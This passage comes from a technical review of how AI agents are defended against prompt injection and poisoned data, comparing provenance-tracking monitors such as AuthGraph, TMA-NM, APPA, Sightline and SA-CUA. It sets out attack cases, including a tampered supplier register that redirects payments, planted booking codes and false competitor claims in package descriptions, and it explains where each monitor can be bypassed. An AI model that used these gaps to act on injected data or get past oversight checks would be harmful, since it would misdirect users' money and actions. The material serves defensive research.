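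Das and colleagues' Trojan Hippo would be a reasonable starting point, since neither Louck nor the PerMIT team wrote it and both have reported results on it. Its planted text arrives through an untrusted tool and is meant to leak private data, so the tester would have to add cases where the text passes through a trusted tool first, and include false values as well as instructions.

If MemLineage allowed most formatter echoes even when it could see the tool's inputs, Louck's criticism of lineage would hold for a real system as well as for the baseline. If CaMeL and FIDES with labelled memory stopped nearly all of those echoes, Jiang and colleagues' objection would be correct, and the 68% would come from a setup that developers can avoid.

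## When the right source returns the wrong data

Suppose an attacker has changed Harlow Printing's record, and `find_supplier` returns the account ending in 9082. A monitor that records the firm's register as the number's source is correct, even though the number is wrong. AuthGraph, an origin-tracking system, leaves this case to content checks. But, as *Utility Under Attack* argued about false memories, a content check could reject the number only if it already had the right one to compare it with.

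### AuthGraph's comparison of sources

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, built AuthGraph to compare where each argument in a tool call came from with where the user's request implies it should come from. It works in three steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the calls it expects and, for each argument that matters for security, which tools may supply the value.
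2. A second model records what the agent actually does as a graph of calls, arguments and results.
3. A checker compares the two. It blocks calls unrelated to the task, then looks for each sensitive value in the original output of the tool that should have supplied it.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has planted an instruction in a hotel listing to use the flight code EVIL-123. The plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search, which returned only FL-456 and FL-789, so the checker blocks the booking. It would also stop a payment to an account number that appeared only in a forged email, if the plan named the supplier register as the source.

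Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. These are the results with GPT-4o, an older model:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

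The completion rates are for runs without an attack. AuthGraph kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness. The source check contributed a lot to its security, since 18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without it.

The first limitation Wang and colleagues list is that an attacker can tamper with the expected tool's own data, such as the records behind the flight search. The false value then comes from the right tool, so it passes the check, as in the relay attack on the supplier register.

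The checker's fallback for values it can't find word for word wouldn't help either. It asks a language model whether planted text dictated the value, and the model is allowed to flag the value only if it can quote an instruction to use it. A changed account number comes with no such instruction. The word-for-word search may also miss some echoes. If the register replies "No match for 'Harlow Printing, account ending 9082'", the attacker's number appears in the expected tool's output only because the register repeated the query.

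#### Cases left out of the results

Wang and colleagues also exclude attacks in which the user told the agent to rely on the poisoned source. In one, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a certain folder. An attacker has planted an instruction in the file to invite a different address. Write π(*t*) for what AuthGraph's rules can observe of a run *t*, namely the sequence of tools and the type of source behind each argument. Then

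π(honest run) = π(attacked run),

so any check that uses only π must give both runs the same verdict. The argument against labelling by tool name had the same form.

About 40% of AgentDyn tasks delegate trust in this way. Two attacks of this kind got through in 60 samples, and the reported figures exclude them. Wang and colleagues argue that the user chose to trust the file, so the agent stayed within its authority. That is a reasonable way to define what AuthGraph should enforce, but it doesn't reduce the harm. The argument also fits the invoice agent poorly, because when a bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the March invoice, the planning model, not the bookkeeper, chooses the source for the account number.

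They suggest content checks for these cases. A filter might catch the instruction in Alice's file, but not a file in which the attacker had only replaced her address.

### One compromised channel in TMA-NM

TMA-NM, the monitor that requires endorsement for values from untrusted items, seems better suited to this case. Louck argues that requiring two independent parties to raise a label "bounds the damage of any single compromised channel".

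Whether it does depends on how the false number reaches the agent. Suppose that `find_supplier` is on the trusted list, that the bank would report a different holder for the account ending in 9082, and that the bookkeeper hasn't approved the payment. The published algorithm then gives these results:

| Where 9082 appears | Untrusted items behind it | Parties that confirm it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
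| A forged email | The email | None | Refused |
| A forged email and the altered register | The email | The register | Refused |
| The altered register only | None | The monitor doesn't ask | Allowed |

Louck's claim holds in the second row, where the payment needs two confirmations and the compromised register supplies one. In the third row, the payment needs no confirmation, so an attacker who can alter the register is better off not sending an email.

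This comparison is an inference from the algorithm. Louck doesn't present it, and it wasn't tested on the released code. But it is supported by the paper's list of limitations, where Louck says that values from a trusted tool lead to action without any prompt to the user. Louck recommends requiring more confirmations for large or irreversible payments, and the user's approval for the riskiest actions. Those rules would help here only if the monitor applied them before checking for untrusted items.

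*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) states a similar condition for a different design, in which each channel's trust level limits how far its reports can change the agent's beliefs. Even 50 false reports from a low-trust channel never overturned a belief based on four trusted reports. The paper says this holds only while the attacker is confined to a low-trust channel, and its tests assumed that every channel had the correct trust level.

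### The test with compromised parties

Louck did test what happens when trusted parties are compromised, using three models:

| Compromised parties | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded, monitor ignores domains | Attacks that succeeded, monitor checks domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

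The third row, which would cover two services from one vendor, shows why the domain check matters.

In these tests of false vouching, the attacker made a trusted party confirm a malicious value that had reached the agent some other way. The 0% in the first row implies that the value came from an untrusted item. If the compromised party had been its only source, the algorithm would have found no untrusted item and allowed the action without counting confirmations. These results therefore support Louck's claim for the second row of the earlier table, but the third row remains untested.

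A tester could check that row simply by having a trusted tool return a false value that appears nowhere else and counting how often the agent acts on it. The monitor should allow every such action, so the attack's success rate would depend only on how often the model proposes one.

### Lawful writers and claims about others

The attacks so far involve tampering or a stolen password. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes one that needs neither. A coding agent has to choose between two software packages in a public registry, connreef and poolwarden. The registry's data favours connreef, whose latest release is 14 months newer and which has 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's publisher falsely states in its own package description that connreef is frozen and that poolwarden is its maintained successor, and the agent installs poolwarden.

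The publisher used its own account, wrote in its own entry and gave the agent no instructions. An origin label would correctly name the publisher as the author. Louck, who designed TMA-NM, and the two co-authors accept that TMA-NM's label would be correct too.

Louck and colleagues examined twelve published defences and found that each checks one of three things: whether the text came from an acceptable source, how much it influenced the decision, or whether the resulting action serves the user's goal. None of these checks distinguishes the false claim from ordinary marketing, because the registry is an acceptable source, descriptions are supposed to influence the choice, and the user did ask for a package.

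They propose asking whether the writer is entitled to make claims about that subject, which they call standing. A publisher may describe its own package, but it has no standing to declare a competitor's package frozen. The rule is

admissible(*s*, *u*, *p*, *v*) = true if *s* = *u* or *s* ∈ authority(*p*), and false otherwise.

Here *s* is the party making the claim, *u* is the party the claim is about, *p* is the property claimed and *v* is its claimed value. The set authority(*p*) contains the parties that the registry has designated to speak about that property. For example, the registry may declare any package deprecated. Because *v* doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the rule can be applied without checking whether the claim is true.

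A language model has to apply the rule, because package descriptions are ordinary prose. The model looks for claims about other available packages. If the publisher has no authority to make such a claim, the system removes that sentence and the agent chooses again.

#### How well the standing check worked

Louck and colleagues wrote 72 attacks covering four package registries and ran each on two models, for 144 decisions. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 131 of the 144. The standing check with sentence removal stopped 130 of those 131 and changed none of 348 choices between genuine packages.

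In a test with one model, presenting each description as a quotation from its publisher stopped none of the 72 attacks. The model repeated the attribution and then relied on the claim anyway. A warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the successes to 51. Valid signatures barely helped in a separate test, where 69 of 72 attacks succeeded. Half the replies in that test cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

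The results were weaker on 13 further models. The attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions, and in 44 of those 426 the agent still chose the attacker's package after the system removed the sentence. Attacks survived on seven models, though Louck and colleagues had predicted at most one. Not all 44 are evidence that the false claim still worked, because in 28 of the 426 decisions the agent made the same choice even when the system deleted the whole description.

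The check unsurprisingly flagged all 72 attacks, since the researchers wrote them to contain claims about competitors. Its results on real text are more informative. It flagged 6 of 645 pairs of genuine packages or products, but when a second model ran the same check on most of those pairs, the two models agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged. The check also flagged 89 of 90 shopping scenarios that the paper says were released by "another group". The paper's reference list credits that earlier work to the same three authors, so this result isn't independent evidence.

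The check can also remove true warnings. If one developer reports a security hole in another's package, the check treats the report like a false claim about a competitor. The registry can prevent this by designating recognised security teams to report security holes, but somebody has to draw up and maintain the list of teams.

#### What standing means for the supplier register

The standing check would not stop the relay. The attacker uses Harlow Printing's login to change Harlow Printing's account number, so *s* and *u* are the same and the rule allows the change. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this gap for claims that a party makes about itself.

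It would help against a false claim by a different supplier. Suppose Harlow Holdings, a genuine supplier, writes in its own register entry that it now collects payments for Harlow Printing. The register would correctly name Harlow Holdings as the author, but Harlow Holdings has no authority to say where Harlow Printing's payments should go.

### Matching the remedy to the case

The right remedy depends on how the false data got into a correctly identified source.

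| What went wrong | Remedy that fits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a field they had no need to edit | Write permissions for that field | An attacker steals the login of someone who may edit it |
| A permitted writer lied about itself, or an attacker used its login | A second independent source | Both sources copy the same data |
| A permitted writer made a false claim about someone else | A standing check | The text names its subject ambiguously |
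| The data contains an instruction or something plainly dangerous | A content check | The false value looks ordinary |
| No second source is available | User approval | The user has only the agent's screen to go by |

Write permissions matter because agents rarely question a database's contents. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied a database that describes how the parts of a large program fit together. They added entries for a safety check that didn't exist, then asked agents whether the code was protected against a common attack. The agents accepted the false entries in all 269 valid trials, across nine models. The wording of the question contributed to this result. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general security review instead, the agents accepted the entries in only 3% to 55% of trials.

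Anyone with a session on that system could write to the database through a shared login. Making access read-only closed that route, while instructing the agents to be careful had no effect. A firm can't make its whole register read-only if suppliers maintain their own entries, but it can set permissions for each field. It could hold a new account number in a separate field until staff have phoned the supplier to confirm it, and `find_supplier` would keep returning the one ending in 4471 until then. The supplier's phone number needs the same protection, or the attacker could change it too and answer the call.

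Showing the model a record's history is a poor substitute for permissions. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues altered a genuine entry and gave three models both versions. The models accepted the false one in 97% to 100% of trials, apparently because such changes are normal in software. A label identifying the entry's last writer avoids this problem because the monitor, not the model, interprets the change.

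A second source helps only if the attacker hasn't corrupted it too. Tao and Yin gave agents a false tool result and then let them try again. The agents corrected themselves in all 48 fresh attempts and in 47 of 48 reviews of their earlier work when the new evidence was clean, but never when it contained the same error. In the tests by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, letting agents compare several tools reduced acceptance of the false entries from 100% to between 0% and 25%.

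The invoice agent could use the bank as a second source because the bank knows who holds the account. An accounting program that copies the register every night would not be a second source, even if a different company runs it, because by the next morning it would also show the number ending in 9082.

Content checks are better suited to data that is harmful in itself. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted examples of insecure code, the three models they tested accepted them in at most 20% of trials, because the code was recognisably bad whatever its description in the database.

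User approval can cover what remains if the user checks the value somewhere the attacker can't reach. For a supplier the firm has never paid, the bookkeeper could take the account number from a signed contract. Tying the approval to that exact number, as TMA-NM and PerMIT do, ensures that the agent pays the account the bookkeeper checked.

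## What origin tracking costs and who must supply the labels

Even when every label is correct, the "untrusted" label spreads to more data as the agent works, and the monitor may eventually block most of what the user wants done. Someone also has to write the labels and keep them accurate.

### How one note can block twelve payments

Suppose the agent retrieves a note that it saved from one of Harlow Printing's emails, saying that the printer is closed on Friday. The bookkeeper then asks it to pay twelve other suppliers. Staff entered all twelve account numbers in a register that outsiders can't edit, so every number is trusted. But the untrusted note is in the conversation, and the monitor can't tell whether it influenced the model's payment requests. The basic version of FIDES gives everything the model writes the lowest label in the conversation, so all twelve payments count as untrusted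 and the monitor blocks them. This is called over-tainting, or label creep. Reading more trusted text can't raise the lowest label, and over-tainting becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer. If each tool result has a 5% chance of being untrusted, independently of the others, an agent that has read twenty results has a 64% chance of having read at least one untrusted result.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo under defences such as FIDES and CaMeL. Hiding untrusted text behind variables helps only when the model doesn't need to read the text.

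### Estimating which inputs the model used

The monitor could drop the note's label if it knew that the note had played no part in the payments. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, estimate this from the model's attention, the weights that set how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. In a standard transformer, information can pass from one position to another only through attention. Their tool, Sightline, works in three steps:

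1. It runs the model once over a recorded prompt and output. For each of the model's attention heads, it adds up the attention that the output paid to each input.
2. A small statistical model, trained on calls where the right answer is known, turns these sums into a score. This step is needed because a model can read an input without using it.
3. The monitor keeps an input's label if the score reaches a threshold, and drops it otherwise.

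The threshold comes from inputs known to have influenced an output, one from each of *n* groups of related calls. To miss at most a share *α* of real influences, Sightline uses the *k*th lowest of their scores, where

*k* = ⌊*α*(*n* + 1)⌋.

With 199 groups and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

A more obvious method is to delete an input and check whether the output becomes less likely. This fails when the same account number appears in both an email and the register, because deleting one leaves the other. In tests with duplicated content, the deletion method fell close to chance at telling used inputs from unused ones, while Sightline stayed almost perfect.

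The team also replayed tool calls by an agent under attack on AgentDojo, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. With the miss rate set at 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels. The best competing method removed 38.3%. Nearly all the attack calls kept their link to the planted text, and a policy that blocks consequential actions with untrusted labels stopped all 34 of them.

With only 34 attack calls, the true rate of attacks getting through could still be as high as about 10%. The limit on misses is also an average, and it assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which gives attackers a reason to write text that doesn't. The paper proves that an input can determine the output even when the model gives it little attention, so an attacker might search for text with that effect. Misses can also add up over several steps. If each of ten steps had an independent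 5% chance of losing a label, about 40% of chains would lose it somewhere.

Sightline could free the twelve payments, but it wouldn't stop a relay, where the register's label is wrong from the start.

### Postponing labels and recovering from a block

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, keep the cautious rule for spreading labels and change what happens before and after a block. Their monitor, APPA, doesn't require a label for every tool at the outset. If a tool has none, its result counts as "Unknown", which is not a middle level between trusted and untrusted. The monitor keeps two things for each conversation:

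(the lowest label established so far, the set of sources still unknown).

The agent can keep reading, searching and drafting with data whose label is unknown. When it requests an action that needs trusted data, the monitor looks for a registered procedure, called a cast, that can determine the missing label. The firm declares in advance the highest label each cast may give. If no cast applies, the monitor refuses the action.

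A firm could therefore connect `find_supplier` without labelling it and write a cast only when the agent first needs to pay someone. That cast might check who last changed the account number. This saves the firm from labelling tools whose results never reach a consequential action, but somebody still has to write the cast for payments. The proof that casts can't launder data assumes that each cast returns a label no higher than the correct one.

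When APPA blocks an action, it also searches for a permitted way to continue. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no amount of further reading can clear a block caused by a low trust label. Depending on the reason for the block, the agent may instead

- complete a required earlier step, such as a manager's review;
- get a ruling from a person or program authorised to approve that exact call;
- pass the data through a registered transformation or cast;
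- read the untrusted material in a separate copy of the conversation, called a child branch.

The child branch is the most useful of these against over-tainting. It starts with the main conversation's label and reads the email, but it can return only values in a form fixed beforehand, such as a number within a range or a choice from a list. The monitor then discards the branch's text, so the email never enters the main conversation. In the earlier example, a branch could read the note about Friday and return "closed" or "open".

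A branch that reads a forged email can still return 9082 as a valid account number. APPA leaves that value untrusted unless the firm decides that passing the format check is enough to raise its label. If the firm decided this for account numbers, it would recreate the direct echo, with the child branch in place of the formatter.

In tests with three models, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, but those runs repeated the same 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

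Tests with parts of APPA removed measure recovery more directly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full APPA completed about 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. It completed 35% without the suggested ways to continue and 56.5% without child branches. No attacks succeeded against either reduced version, so on these tasks recovery kept the agent useful.

Kravchenko and colleagues also report that two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. They wrote the FIDES policies themselves, which left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. As with Louck's baselines, the result applies to one configuration. APPA did worse than one FIDES version on AgentThreatBench's memory tasks with every model.

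### Counting the confirmations

When a defence blocks an action, the agent can ask the user for approval, so the action need not fail. Kolluri and colleagues argue that studies of these defences have obscured this by testing the defended agent without a user to ask, while letting the undefended agent act without restriction. Commercial agents such as GitHub Copilot already ask before most consequential actions. On this view, a labelling system should be judged by how many of those requests it makes unnecessary.

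They propose measuring the total number of approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks, and the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals each. On AgentDojo, adding labels alone to an ordinary agent cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, uses the labels and policies when planning. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals.

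Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole piece of text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This is convenient but risky for the invoice agent, because a bookkeeper who endorses an email listing ten bills vouches for ten account numbers and may not have checked any of them. Prudentia's evaluation wouldn't reveal this risk, since it counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user always said yes.

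By contrast, each confirmation in TMA-NM covers one exact payment. In Louck's tests, legitimate actions backed by enough independent trusted sources went through automatically, and those based on untrusted information without such backing always needed a one-time confirmation.

Louck varied the required number of sources from one to four and tested actions backed by one to four sources. Actions with at least the required number went through automatically, and the rest needed confirmation. Raising the requirement from two to three therefore meant that every action with exactly two sources needed confirmation. None of 18 attacks succeeded at any setting, because the attackers had no trusted sources. The test therefore measures the burden of a higher requirement but not its benefit, which appears only when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources.

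The invoice firm might have only two independent sources for an account number, its register and the bank. If three were required, the bookkeeper would have to confirm every payment based on an emailed account number, including the genuine ones. Louck's figure of 100% for legitimate actions doesn't reflect this extra work, because it covers only actions that already had enough sources. When Louck switched off the rule that lets sources raise a label, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. It is unclear how often a real firm would have two sources available.

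Asking the user is still less disruptive than refusing outright. The deny-by-default lineage system refused every legitimate action whose provenance was inconclusive. Computing time hardly matters, since TMA-NM's check takes about a millionth of a second, compared with about two seconds for a language model acting as judge.

### Publisher, firm or user

A tool's publisher knows the code and can label the tool once for all its customers. In January 2026, Doshi and colleagues proposed compulsory MCP labels that would work this way. The labels would cover trust, what the tool can do, and how confidential its data is, and a value of "unsure" could make the monitor ask the user. Doshi and colleagues checked the idea in a small formal model, where the rules blocked every unsafe flow and still permitted safe ones, but they had not yet built the enforcement software.

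In an open market of tools, a dishonest publisher could falsely declare its outputs verified. Doshi and colleagues suggest approved vendors or certification, which would help with that, but not with an honest publisher who doesn't know enough to choose the right label. For example, the company that sells the supplier-register software may have one customer whose staff enter all the bank details and another whose suppliers enter their own, so no single label in the tool's declaration would be right for both.

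MCP has not made trust labels compulsory. In March, Model Context Protocol listed five open proposals, including the draft on trust and sensitivity annotations mentioned earlier, which GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in production. The group discussing these proposals can only make recommendations, according to its charter from Model Context Protocol. The July specification was the largest revision since the protocol's launch, but the main changes announced by Model Context Protocol (2026) concern scaling, extensions and authorization.

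One change in that revision could help with echoes across calls. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol no longer keeps sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls gives the client an identifier, which the client later passes back as an ordinary argument. If `notes` worked this way, Monday's call would return an identifier labeled untrusted. Friday's call would have to include that identifier, so the call-boundary rule would mark the retrieved note as untrusted. This would work only if the monitor kept the identifier's label between conversations. A notes service could also still let clients search old text by supplier name, without the identifier.

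The firm that deploys the agent is better placed than the publisher to label the register because it controls who can edit each field. But as with PraisonAI's trust levels, whoever maintains the labels must be told whenever edit permissions change, unless the monitor reads those permissions directly from the register.

Of the three, only users know what they meant. The bookkeeper can say which Harlow company to pay, but is a poor source for general labels and probably doesn't know who can edit the register.

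### Hiding the screen by default

Labelling is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. A screenshot mixes the site's own buttons with strangers' comments, and has no separate tool results to label. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, use software to assign the labels. Their system, SA-CUA, hides the content of every page or document from the planning model by default and reveals only what it classifies as not user-generated. Menus, toolbars and the address bar stay visible.

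An item counts as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can affect what it displays. The timestamp on a forum post is therefore user-generated, because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is not. An account number that suppliers can edit is also user-generated, even if staff typed the current one.

A language model writes rules for each type of page, such as "forum post". It works from the accessibility tree, the description of a page's structure that programs provide for screen readers. All names and text in the tree are replaced by their lengths, so an attacker's words can't influence which rules the model proposes. A later check reads the text but can only remove rules.

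Seip and colleagues compared the method with untrusted content masking (UCM), which shows everything except what it has identified as untrusted. These are the results on 115 hand-labelled web pages:

| Method | Model that writes the rules | Untrusted free text revealed | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| SA-CUA | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 56.3% |
| UCM | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
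| UCM | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |

Almost all of SA-CUA's mistakes are hiding content that the agent could safely have seen, and it hides more than half of that content. Short values are an exception, because an optional shortcut reveals text that matches a pattern such as a price, date or rating, on the grounds that such text can't contain an instruction. With the shortcut on, SA-CUA revealed about 60% of the untrusted short values. A false rating like the one in the noodle-ordering example could reach the agent this way.

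When the agent needs a hidden value for an action, a part of the system that hasn't seen the value works out what to expect from trusted sources, such as the user's contact book. Ordinary software then compares the two. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planning model, the results were:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent: attacks that succeeded | Ordinary agent: tasks completed | SA-CUA: attacks that succeeded | SA-CUA: tasks completed |
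|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 with instructions presented as part of the job | 46.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 86.2% |
| 78 with a false value | 43.6% | 53.4% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 36 general computer tasks, no attack | – | 58.3% | – | 30.6% |
| 99 web tasks, no attack | – | 90.9% | – | 50.5% |

The second row is especially relevant because the attacks replaced a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as a lookalike email address. SA-CUA stopped them all and completed nearly as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The drop in completed tasks is much clearer in the last two rows, where many tasks depend on strangers' text that the agent cannot check independently. For example, if a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence that it does.

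SA-CUA still relies on people for some of its labels. The user has to list trusted websites and contacts at the start, and the tests assume that nobody has compromised any of these sites or contacts. Seip and colleagues also accepted GitHub as a reference for checking values because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible, although strangers write much of what GitHub hosts.
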